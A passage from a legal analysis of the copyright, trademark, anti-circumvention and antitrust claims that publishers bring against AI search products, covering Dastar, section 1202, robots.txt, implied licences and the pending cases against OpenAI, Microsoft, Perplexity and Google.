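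Owners of famous marks can also sue for dilution, the weakening or tarnishing of a mark, without showing that anyone was confused. Ziff Davis brought this claim against OpenAI over seven of its brands. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, let it proceed only for Mashable. He found that the complaint's audience figures for CNET, IGN and the others did not show that the general public widely recognised those marks. A local newspaper would have even more difficulty showing this recognition.

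### Why *Dastar* leaves most uncredited writers without a trademark claim

Twentieth Century Fox held the television rights to *Crusade in Europe*, Dwight Eisenhower's wartime memoir, and arranged for Time, Inc. to make a series from it, which first aired in 1949. Time assigned its copyright in the series to Fox, which never renewed it. In 1995 a company called Dastar copied the tapes, edited them and sold them as its own video set without mentioning the series. Fox and others sued under the Lanham Act, arguing that Dastar had misrepresented the origin of the videos.

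In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods on sale, not whoever created the ideas or words inside them. Dastar had made its own tapes, so the Court ruled in its favor on this point. The Court worried that a duty to credit authors would act as a second copyright with no end date. It also thought the duty unworkable, because a film may draw on many earlier works. It declined to make sellers search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". An AI search answer that draws on fifty web pages would raise the same difficulty.

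Most courts have since applied *Dastar* to works still under copyright. If an answer repeats the reporter's line about pickup trucks at the marina and names nobody, the reporter generally has no trademark claim for reverse passing off, which means presenting someone else's work as one's own. Cohere argued that *Dastar* protected it too. McMahon disagreed because the publishers were complaining of ordinary passing off, in which a company puts another's name on its own product.

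Trademark law therefore gives AI companies a slightly perverse incentive to leave out attribution. They take a trademark risk when they credit a newspaper with a sentence it may not have published, but almost none when they repeat the newspaper's real sentence without credit.

### What section 1202 forbids

Copyright management information (CMI) includes the title, author, owner, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany a work. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, describes section 1202 as requiring that this information be copied along with the work. The wording of the statute is narrower, because it forbids people to remove or alter the information. For a claim under section 1202(b)(1), a publisher must prove four things:

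1. The article carried CMI.
2. The defendant removed or altered it.
3. The defendant did so intentionally.
4. The defendant had reason to know that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

Section 1202(b)(3) separately covers anyone who distributes copies knowing that someone has removed the CMI without permission. Section 1202(a) covers false CMI only if the defendant knew it was false and meant to aid or hide infringement, so it would not cover a byline that a language model invents by accident.

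These claims attract publishers because a court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation. Owners can generally sue without having registered their copyrights, and many online publishers never register theirs. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, nonetheless ranked these claims among the weakest copyright claims against AI companies.

Liability under section 1202 depends heavily on intent. BuzzFeed ran a picture by the freelance photographer Gregory Mango in a news story without his permission and credited someone else. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld an award of damages under section 1202. According to the law firm Finnegan (2020), the court reasoned that the false credit implied BuzzFeed had permission, and so concealed BuzzFeed's infringement.

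In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), the Second Circuit rejected Elliot McGucken's claims over removed CMI and an added watermark. Contributors had uploaded 337 of his photographs to Shutterstock, a stock-picture site, without his consent. Shutterstock's software strips the embedded data from every file it receives and adds the company's watermark. The judges accepted that Shutterstock knew it was removing CMI, but the company explained that it did so mainly to keep out viruses and personal information, and McGucken had no evidence to the contrary. The watermark claim failed because nothing suggested that Shutterstock had added the watermark to hide infringement.

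In August 2026, California judge Charles Breyer took the same approach to AI training when he dismissed a case against Meta. Austin Beaulier publishes 3D models under Creative Commons licences and had marked some of his work "NoAI". He alleged that Meta downloaded his models and converted them into training data without the credit and licence details. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Breyer found that these details were lost as a side effect of converting every file in the same way, and that using the models inside Meta was not "distribution". MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026) reports that Breyer gave Beaulier 21 days to amend the complaint.

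Automating the removal does not fully excuse it, because an engineer could write a script specifically to delete copyright notices. But the publisher would need evidence of that purpose, such as an internal message or a line of code written to remove bylines.

### Whether publishers can bring the claim at all

Raw Story and AlterNet, two online news publishers, sued OpenAI in February 2024 under section 1202 alone. They said OpenAI had removed authors' names and other details from their articles before training on them. McMahon dismissed the case that November because the publishers had not shown the concrete injury the Constitution requires for a federal lawsuit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's data scraping wins big as Raw Story's copyright lawsuit dismissed* quotes her view that the likelihood of ChatGPT reproducing one of their articles "seems remote".

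Other judges in the same courthouse disagreed. In a case brought by The Intercept, Judge Jed Rakoff held that the harm resembled one that courts have long recognised in copyright suits, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Judge Stein also found in April 2025 that the news publishers before him could sue.

On 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit vacated McMahon's dismissal of Raw Story's suit against OpenAI and sent the case back (McDermott 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The vote was two to one, and the judges did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law (Faisal 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story still has to prove intent, and *McGucken* is binding on that point.

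### Training data or fetched pages

The section 1202 claim furthest along against OpenAI concerns the removal of credits from training data. OpenAI says a raw web page contains thousands of lines of code, with the byline mixed in, and that its scripts kept the readable text and discarded the rest. The publishers argue that if the credits had stayed in the training data, ChatGPT would repeat them whenever it reproduced an article, and users would see whose work it was.

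OpenAI has three answers. Like Shutterstock, it says it lost the credits incidentally while pursuing another purpose. It also says that removing CMI for the sake of a fair use cannot aid infringement, because a fair use is not an infringement. Judge Chhabria of the Northern District of California accepted that argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Finally, OpenAI denies that anything was concealed. The two sides' experts found 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, and OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts never tested whether a model trained on text with its credits intact would reproduce those credits correctly. According to PPC Land, the publishers want Stein to rule in their favour now on three elements of the claim.

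Much the same analysis would apply to retrieval. Browse probably discards some of the page's code and credits when it cuts an excerpt for the prompt, but it has a plain technical reason for doing so. It also keeps the page's address so that the answer can link to the article. A publisher would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI cut the byline to hide something. If Stein finds retrieval fair, the reasoning in *Kadrey* would defeat the claim anyway.

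Section 1202(b)(3) is more likely to apply to the answer itself. OpenAI argued in the Ziff Davis case that ChatGPT displays text but does not distribute copies. Stein let the claim proceed, partly because OpenAI's terms of use allegedly transfer ownership of each output to the user. Ziff Davis had also attached what it said were complete copies of its articles, some from ChatGPT and some from training data that OpenAI had published.

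Courts have not settled how complete a copy must be for section 1202(b) to apply. In a suit over GitHub's coding assistant, a California judge held that the section covers only identical copies. The programmers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument in February 2026. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, and its allies filed a brief supporting the judge. They argue that the law covers removing CMI from a copy, not leaving it off a similar new text, and that without this limit the section would become a dangerous "super-copyright". Requiring identical copies would protect nearly every paraphrased answer, but it would also let a company avoid liability by changing a few words per paragraph.

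A source link may itself be CMI, since the statute's definition includes "links to such information". OpenAI told Stein that some of the outputs Ziff Davis complained about did contain CMI because they linked to its articles. Stein did not need to decide whether such links count, because the published training data had none. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in a brief in another case (EFF (2026)) that web addresses identify locations, not owners, authors or titles. The EFF wants to protect people who link to and embed web pages from section 1202 claims, but its argument would weaken OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading is better when the link opens a page with a byline, but less clearly so when the page no longer exists.

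Applied to the 1,000-word hurricane feature, the two kinds of claim cover different answers:

| What the answer does | Trademark claim | Section 1202 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Invents three paragraphs and presents them as the magazine's | Plausible, on McMahon's reasoning | Unlikely, because nobody knew the credit was false |
| Repeats eight of ten paragraphs with no name or link | Generally barred by *Dastar* | Possible, if the publisher can prove knowledge and the court accepts a near-complete copy |
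| Repeats the same paragraphs with a working link | None | Weak, though the copying may still infringe |
| Gives the hour of landfall with no source | None | None |

### How often the credit is wrong

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 study by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers. The tools were asked to name each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The study used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37 per cent and Grok 3 on 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times. The tools sometimes linked to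 a syndicated copy instead of the original, and publishers with licensing deals had no guarantee of correct credit.

People rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, so those rates don't measure how often ordinary answers cite the wrong page. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025, came closer to normal use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or misleading credit, in 31 per cent of answers and a major accuracy problem in 20 per cent. Gemini did much worse than the others, mainly because of its sourcing. The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they were judging how AI tools handled their own reporting, but their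 concern for accurate credit also qualified them to judge it.

Both studies tested models that the companies have since replaced, so neither rate is a reliable measure of how current products perform. The figure of 63 out of 68 in OpenAI's 2026 brief is more recent, but it measures whether a user could have recognised a reproduced passage, not whether ChatGPT credited it correctly.

Wrong citations only slightly weaken the argument from good faith, which already carried little weight. Crediting the wrong newspaper by mistake is not dishonest. But the company can't cite its practice of giving credit as evidence of good faith towards a publisher it failed to credit. A company that learned of a high error rate and kept advertising its sources as reliable would also look worse than one that fixed the problem.

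Dead links and irrelevant pages do more harm to the argument that links let readers check an answer, because they give readers nothing to check it against. Readers who click will notice the problem, but for those who don't, a respected newspaper's name beside an unsupported sentence makes the answer seem more trustworthy than it is.

An attribution error would matter most to answer C, the 60-word quotation, because its defence depends partly on careful credit. If the answer credits the quotation to a different magazine, the user compares the accounts of the storm under the wrong names, and the company loses much of its reason for needing the writer's exact words. To show that this was more than an isolated mistake, the publisher would need to test the product version that wrote the answer, using questions like those its own readers ask.

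## Crawler rules, implied licences and access controls

A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI search answers can post instructions for crawlers, set its server to refuse their requests, or put the articles behind a paywall. These steps affect whether an AI company can claim that the publisher agreed to the copying, and whether the company broke a separate law by accessing the articles, but they don't change what copyright protects.

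### What robots.txt can express

Robots.txt is a plain text file that anyone can read by adding "/robots.txt" to a website's address. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each may or may not visit. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but stay out of its training data could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

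The slash stands for the whole site. The newspaper can specify crawlers and pages in this format but not purposes, so it can't allow a crawler to index an article but not summarise it, or to quote only 30 words with a link. It can treat uses differently only if the AI company runs a differently named crawler for each. The file also covers only the newspaper's own site, so blocking OpenAI's crawlers doesn't affect a copy that Bing has already indexed or that another site has republished.

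A crawler can ignore robots.txt. Ziff Davis argued that doing so violated section 1201(a) of the Copyright Act, which forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a protected work. Judge Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He wrote that robots.txt controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and that disregarding a request is not circumvention, which means something closer to decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. He distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania case about the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, because in that case a site's robots.txt file did prevent users from seeing the archived pages.

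Ziff Davis also sought to add allegations that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt, that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on it, and that OpenAI then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it because compliance was hindering its employees. Three days later, Judge Stein refused to allow the additions because, even if the allegations were true, robots.txt stopped only crawlers whose makers chose to obey it.

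### Permission inferred from silence

A crawler rule can show what a site owner agreed to even if it is only a request, and OpenAI's fallback defence relies on this. If Stein decides that Browse is not fair use, OpenAI wants him to find that the publishers impliedly licensed whatever OpenAI copied before they blocked it.

OpenAI announced its browsing agent, ChatGPT-User, in March 2023 and told site owners how to keep it out. OpenAI says the publishers actively managed their robots.txt files, knew or had reason to know about its bots, and left the agent unblocked. It adds that search engines have copied nearly the whole web for decades on the understanding that owners who object will opt out, and that the publishers run scrapers of their own. The public copy of its brief gives only some of the blocking dates:

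| Publisher | Blocked the agent in robots.txt | Refused its requests at the server |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nearly a year after the announcement | April 2024 |
| The Intercept | January 2024 | Blacked out |
| Daily News group, Center for Investigative Reporting, Ziff Davis | Blacked out | Blacked out |

The Times had already blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in August 2023. OpenAI can argue that by blocking one of its bots and not the other, the newspaper chose to allow the other.

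The broad principle comes from *De Forest Radio v. United States* (1927), a patent case. During the First World War, AT&T told the US government it would not interfere with the manufacture of radio tubes covered by its patent rights. It also supplied drawings and let outside experts watch its production. The Supreme Court inferred a licence from that conduct. Unlike the publishers, who did nothing, AT&T had actively helped.

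In *Field v. Google* (2006), Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, posted 51 of his works on his own website. He knew that Google would store copies and offer them to searchers through "Cached" links, and that one line of code would prevent it, but he left the line out because he wanted to sue. The judge held that Field had given Google an implied licence to make the copies, and that the copying was also fair use. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), a Philadelphia judge reached a similar result against an author who offered his writing free online and knew how to opt out. But the judge let Parker pursue claims over copies that the search engines kept showing after he sued, because filing a lawsuit can revoke a licence given without payment.

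Under *Parker*, any implied licence may have ended when the Times sued in December 2023, rather than when it blocked the browsing agent, probably some weeks later. The licence may have ended much sooner, or never begun, because the Times says in its complaint that it raised intellectual property concerns with OpenAI in April 2023. OpenAI could answer that those talks were about training, in which case Stein would need to see what the Times objected to.

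Field and Parker also knew what the search engines would do with their pages. Google's cached copy was a labelled snapshot with a link to the live page. A newspaper that read OpenAI's 2023 announcement learned that a bot might visit on a user's behalf, but had less reason to foresee that the resulting answers might replace its articles.

In New York, the main obstacle to an implied-licence defence is *Meltwater*, a 2013 case the Associated Press won against a news-clipping service. Meltwater argued that AP's customers had licensed its crawler by not using robots.txt to exclude it. Judge Cote held that an implied licence needs a meeting of minds between owner and user. She thought Meltwater's rule would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorised copying, when the copyist should get permission. She also said robots.txt could not communicate which uses an owner allowed.

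OpenAI addresses only the last of these reasons. It says Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, so Cote wrongly assumed that the file was an on-off switch for all crawling. OpenAI argues that publishers can now say which uses they permit because each purpose has a separate agent. That correction is fair, and it makes an unblocked agent better evidence of consent than it was in 2013, but it does not answer Cote's objection about who has to act. The Second Circuit has also said that courts should find implied licences only in narrow circumstances, such as when one person creates a work at another's request and hands it over. *Field*, *Parker* and *Meltwater* do not bind Stein, but *Meltwater* fits the Second Circuit's approach better than the other two.

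The defence also fits some of the copies better than others. By OpenAI's count, nearly all the disputed copies are Bing snippets, which it received without visiting the publishers' sites. Blocking ChatGPT-User would not have stopped them, so the publishers' failure to block it is weak evidence that they agreed to those copies. OpenAI would have to infer that permission from the publishers letting Microsoft's crawler index their pages for search.

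OpenAI also cites the opt-out to rebut the claim of market harm, arguing that publishers who objected to the visits could have prevented them. In the Google Books case, Judge Leval counted Google's willingness to remove books on request among the restrictions he approved, but it was one of several, and Google removed the text from its own display. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI may still find its reporting in ChatGPT, taken from a snippet or a republished copy.

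### Ignoring a block or getting past a paywall

Once a publisher has blocked a company's agent, the company can no longer claim an implied licence from the publisher's silence and must rely on fair use. The block does not by itself defeat fair use, which exists for uses the owner has not allowed. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose, the music publisher had refused 2 Live Crew permission for its parody, and the Supreme Court did not count the refusal against the group's fair use defence.

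The Second Circuit went further in *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014). Swatch held an earnings call with invited analysts, and the operator told them not to record it for publication. Bloomberg obtained a recording anyway and sent it to its subscribers. The court found fair use, reasoning that financial journalism would suffer badly if reporters could use only authorised sources. An AI company could make the same argument about a site's instructions to crawlers. But Swatch was not selling the recording, so a publisher that charges for its articles can show a loss that Swatch could not.

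Sag would place that loss under the fourth factor, where he thinks lawful access "may be relevant" in appropriate circumstances. The harm then depends on what the company avoided paying. If its software gets behind a paywall, the publisher loses at least the price readers pay. If it ignores robots.txt on a free page, the publisher loses no subscription and can claim only a licence fee, which brings back the circularity problem. This approach seems to me the most workable, because a judge can apply it without deciding how badly the company behaved.

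Others would give unlawful access more weight. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was a separate use and was not fair. Sag rejects that division. If Stein followed Alsup, a company that broke through a paywall could not excuse the copy it took by pointing to the quality of its answer. The Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 report, concluding that knowing use of pirated or illegally accessed works should count against fair use but not decide the question. The Copyright Alliance would give such knowledge more weight, while Leval, who thinks good faith is irrelevant, would presumably count only the lost subscriptions.

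Each of these positions requires evidence of how the software got the text. In the Tow Center's 2025 test of AI search tools, the free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine had blocked Perplexity's crawlers. The tool may have read the articles, or it may have found them quoted or described on sites that were open to it. Some publishers also send the full text of paywalled articles to search crawlers so that the articles appear in results, and a crawler that receives a page this way has not circumvented the paywall.

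Bypassing access controls can also be unlawful in itself. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit explained that section 1201 targets the bypassing, not how people later use the material. An AI company could therefore win on fair use and still owe damages for circumvention, which a court can set at $200 to $2,500 per act.

### *Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity*

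In October 2025, Reddit brought a section 1201 claim against Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit licenses its posts, nearly all written by its users, to Google and OpenAI but not to Perplexity. It says that it keeps scrapers off its own site, so they take extracts of its posts from Google's results pages.

Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, which uses hidden browser tests and CAPTCHAs. SerpApi sells a tool that allegedly gets past SearchGuard by routing requests through other computers and imitating human behaviour. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used the tool to run searches, collected the extracts and wrote answers from them. Reddit says it tested this by publishing a post that only Google's crawler could reach, and found the contents in Perplexity's answers within hours. Reddit (2025) also alleges that SerpApi and two other scrapers opened almost three billion results pages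 containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

On 31 July 2026 a judge in the Manhattan federal court let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to text that any person may read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only for its residents. The judge also thought that at least some of the extracts, which run to several sentences, were original enough for copyright protection. Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention, not only as SerpApi's customer, because it allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them.

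The judge dismissed three claims. One relied on section 1201(b), which covers tools for defeating limits on copying, but SearchGuard only restricts access. The other two, for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, were in substance copyright claims brought under state law. A claim that the two companies conspired to get past SearchGuard survived.

Eleven days earlier, a California judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi over the same system. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave Google 21 days to try again on part of it. One difficulty was that many results pages contain nothing copyrighted for SearchGuard to protect, according to an excerpt in Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*. For pages that do contain copyrighted work,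 Google had to show that the copyright owners had authorised it to guard that work. Loeb & Loeb reports that the New York judge distinguished the California ruling on this ground, because Reddit had described contract terms that limited how Google could use its posts and required protection against unauthorised access.

That makes the ruling harder for an ordinary newspaper to use, because one that lets Google index its site without a contract has no such terms to point to. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises companies to write down who may use their data and who may protect it. A newspaper could also add a login or CAPTCHA, which would be much closer to SearchGuard than to robots.txt. Blocking OpenAI's published IP addresses probably falls in between, since the block works only until the crawler changes address.

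The court decided only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could amount to circumvention. It did not consider whether Perplexity's answers were fair use. The circumvention theory also has little bearing on the snippets in the OpenAI case, because Bing returned them in response to ChatGPT's own queries, and there is no sign that OpenAI had to get past a barrier.

### Google's one crawler

OpenAI's separate agents let a publisher refuse one use without giving up the others. Google offered a narrower choice in the period covered by Penske Media's lawsuit. Penske owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *The Hollywood Reporter*. As of February 2026, when Penske filed its main brief, publishers had these options:

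| Publisher's step | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Block Google-Extended, a setting for Gemini | Unchanged | Google may still use the page |
| Add a "nosnippet" tag | Listed, but with no extract | Google does not write from the page |
| Block Googlebot, the search crawler | Largely gone | Google does not write from the page |

Publishers can use the tag to opt out, but a headline without an extract is likely to attract fewer clicks. PPC Land (2026) quotes the head of the magazine publisher People Inc. on blocking: "If we block them, we then block search also."

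Penske sued Google in September 2025 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and did not claim copyright infringement. Penske argued that publishers had long let Google copy their pages in exchange for visitors, and that Google now used its search monopoly to demand material for AI answers as well, without paying. Google replied that it has no duty to index publishers on the terms they prefer. Whitford (2025), in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*, reports that Google also said Penske had not shown that the two companies had an agreement.

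The case was before Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, who had ruled in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist in search. At a hearing he seemed receptive to Penske. Search Engine Journal reports that he asked whether the monopoly let Google build on publishers' work while its competitors paid millions for content. But in March 2026 he had dismissed a suit by local newspaper owners in Arkansas and Mississippi, partly because they had not plausibly alleged a Google monopoly in online news, according to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026).

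On 30 September 2026 Mehta dismissed Penske's case too, and a similar one by the education company Chegg. He wrote that the publishers had shown only that they expected traffic in return for free access, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, adds that Mehta was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google reuses without payment, but thought any remedy should come from Congress, not antitrust law. Google has meanwhile begun paying about 100 publishers in a trial covering AI Overviews and its other AI products, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Penske and Chegg could appeal, normally within 30 days of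 a final judgment, so anyone relying on the ruling should check whether they did.

Mehta did not decide whether AI Overviews infringe copyright, but his reasoning could matter if a publisher sued Google for infringement and Google claimed an implied licence. Google could point out that the publisher had let Googlebot crawl its site for years. The publisher's better reply, drawn from the table above, is that this is weak evidence of consent to AI Overviews, because the publisher would have lost its place in search by blocking Googlebot. The publisher could also argue that if its hope of receiving visitors never became an agreement, Google's hope of writing summaries didn't either. That argument is incomplete, because a licence can rest on one side's consent without any bargain.

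## The pending cases and what each can decide

The suits most likely to produce a fair use ruling on AI search answers are all in the federal court in Manhattan. Reddit's, Penske's and Raw Story's cases are less likely to produce one because they concern access controls, antitrust law and the removal of credits, respectively.

| Case | Retrieval claims | Latest reported step | Before a fair use ruling |
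|---|---|---|---|
| *In re OpenAI*, Judge Stein. The New York Times, the Daily News group, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept sue OpenAI; some also sue Microsoft | Copying articles for ChatGPT's Browse and for Copilot, and showing their text in answers | All sides moved for summary judgment in September 2026; Stein accepted 56 outside briefs on 6 November | Oral argument, no date set |
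| *Dow Jones v. Perplexity*, Judge Failla. The *New York Post* is also a plaintiff | Copying articles to write answers, and repeating them in answers | August 2025: Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California | Evidence, then summary judgment motions |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica v. Perplexity*. Merriam-Webster is also a plaintiff | The same, for encyclopedia and dictionary entries | November 2025: Perplexity moved to dismiss the claim over answers | The same |
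| *The New York Times v. Perplexity* and *Chicago Tribune v. Perplexity* | The same, for news | April 2026: Perplexity moved to dismiss the claims over answers | The same |
| *CNN v. Perplexity* | Using stories, videos and images | Perplexity moved to narrow the case | The same |
| *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, Judge McMahon. 14 publishers sue | Copying articles, showing full copies and repeating text in answers | November 2025: McMahon refused to dismiss the challenged claims | The same |

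For the Perplexity and Cohere cases, the table gives the latest step that reporters or law firms have covered, so the dockets may contain later orders.

### What each side has asked Judge Stein for

Stein's case is the furthest along. It began as about a dozen suits that came together in his court in April 2025, as Hendrix recounts. Book authors filed some of them, and news publishers, who brought the retrieval claims, filed others.

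On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked for summary judgment, but on different claims:

| Copying | What the AI company wants | What the publishers want |
|---|---|---|
| Training OpenAI's models | A ruling that it was fair use | A ruling that it infringed |
| Pages and snippets for ChatGPT's Browse | A ruling that it was fair use, or that the publishers impliedly licensed it | No ruling yet |
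| Articles used to ground Copilot's answers | Judgment for Microsoft | A ruling that it infringed |
| Text shown in Copilot's answers | Judgment for Microsoft | A ruling that it infringed |

Stein can therefore rule on the Browse claims only through OpenAI's motion. If he grants it on fair use, the publishers lose their claims over Browse's copying unless they win an appeal. If he denies it, neither side has won, and a jury would probably hear the disputed facts. The federal rules also let him rule for the publishers on that motion after notifying both sides, but judges do this less often.

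Winning on its alternative request, for an implied licence, would be a smaller victory for OpenAI because it would leave open whether retrieval is fair use. Even a complete win on Browse might not protect every answer. In the training part of its brief, OpenAI says that claims of substantial similarity between a particular output and an article would need their own infringement analysis.

Both sides have asked for judgment on the Copilot claim, so it could produce the first clear ruling for either side. Microsoft's position differs from OpenAI's because Microsoft runs the Bing index and stores the pages. If Stein held that Microsoft may keep whole articles to write answers, OpenAI could argue that receiving a few lines from Bing must be fair too. A ruling against Microsoft would help the publishers less against OpenAI, which could argue that it mostly received snippets.

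MLex quotes Microsoft as saying that publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding". Since 2023 Microsoft has told site owners that a "noarchive" tag keeps a page out of its chatbot's answers while leaving it in Bing's search results. A newspaper could therefore lose less by refusing Copilot than by refusing Google's AI Overviews. In their October opposition, summarised by PayAuthors, the publishers answer that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

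The publishers want judgment only where a copy is nearly complete. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group set two conditions for each article:

- 80 per cent of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy;
- the two texts must share a run of 16 words.

A 1,000-word article contains 998 three-word sequences, so the copy must contain at least 799 of them to meet the threshold. Changing one word breaks up to three sequences, so about 67 scattered changes, or one word in 15, would take the copy below the threshold. A 30-word Bing snippet contains 28 sequences, under 3 per cent of the article's total. The publishers would leave everything below the threshold to a jury. An article that Microsoft stored in full would easily pass this test, but most of the copies that OpenAI says it received through Browse would fail it. A quick judgment on retrieval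 is therefore more realistic against Microsoft than against OpenAI, whatever happens in the dispute over evidence.

OpenAI answered the publishers' motion on 23 October. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the publishers confuse training with web browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news. The distinction matters for market harm. If people stop visiting a newspaper because ChatGPT can tell them that morning's news, retrieval is the likely cause. OpenAI wants Stein to exclude such losses when he judges training. That is reasonable, but it means the publishers' best evidence of lost readers belongs to the part of their case against OpenAI that they have held back.

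PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026) also dates the alleged handover of Bing's index to OpenAI to between 2019 and 2022. OpenAI launched Browse in early 2023, so these dates suggest the index was used for training rather than Browse, unless OpenAI kept the copy. The brief also cites a message in which an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, a co-founder, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". In its October filing, OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls. A jury might have to decide who is right, although Stein could rule on Browse first if he thought the message concerned only training data.

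### The dispute over ChatGPT's records

The publishers say their retrieval claims against OpenAI are not ready for judgment because the company has withheld evidence. On 9 July 2026, they asked the court to sanction it. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers, relying on an employee's recent testimony, accuse the company of choosing "obstruction" over releasing datasets and ChatGPT logs. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, said OpenAI had for two years misrepresented its ability to search its data for copyrighted articles. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that the publishers accuse it of deleting conversation logs. No ruling on these allegations appears to have followed by early December.

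The outcome could affect Browse more than any single precedent. When a party loses irreplaceable electronic records that it should have kept, the federal rules normally allow a judge to do only what is needed to repair the harm. If the judge finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can presume they were unfavourable, tell a jury it may do so, or even enter judgment against that party. The publishers' claim that OpenAI concealed its search tools raises a separate question of whether OpenAI disobeyed orders or misled the court. If it did, a judge could treat certain facts as proved or bar OpenAI from disputing them.

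Deciding the Browse motion before the sanctions motion would be risky. If Stein presumed that the deleted conversations showed ChatGPT often repeating text from fetched articles, OpenAI could no longer rely on the low copying rate in the surviving logs, at least for the same period. If he found only careless deletion that hurt nobody, the publishers would have to answer the Browse motion with the evidence they have. Stein can postpone a summary judgment motion when the other side shows that it lacks essential facts.

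PPC Land reports that a magistrate judge, who handles evidence disputes for Stein, ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised conversations from its surviving logs. She refused OpenAI's request to suspend the order. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim passages in those conversations, or 1.2 per million. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 passages. OpenAI can fairly call this rare, but a publisher can still sue if one of those passages comes from its article.

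AI companies also object to the examples that publishers choose. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that in *Britannica*, Perplexity attributed the outputs in the complaint to users' "atypical usage". Perplexity has also accused Dow Jones of choosing unrepresentative outputs. The objection is sound in that selected examples don't show how often copying occurs. If a product copies an article once in 10,000 attempts, an investigator who tries 50,000 prompts will find about five examples, and a complaint that attaches all five will make copying look routine.

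Microsoft's low overall rate of copying is a much weaker defence to the five copies themselves, and a judge deciding whether a complaint should proceed does not need to know how often the copying happens. The Daily News group's complaint includes a Copilot output that allegedly reproduced nearly all of a 2024 article about the Yankees' schedule during a solar eclipse. The low rate would matter if the publishers asked Stein to infer from that output that Copilot was replacing the Daily News for many readers.

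Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the authors' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, while logs of Copilot conversations showed no such copying for 202 titles. These results can differ this much and both be right, because the expert tested what the models had memorised and the logs recorded what people asked for. Neither result measures copying from a fetched page.

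### What the Justice Department's statement covers

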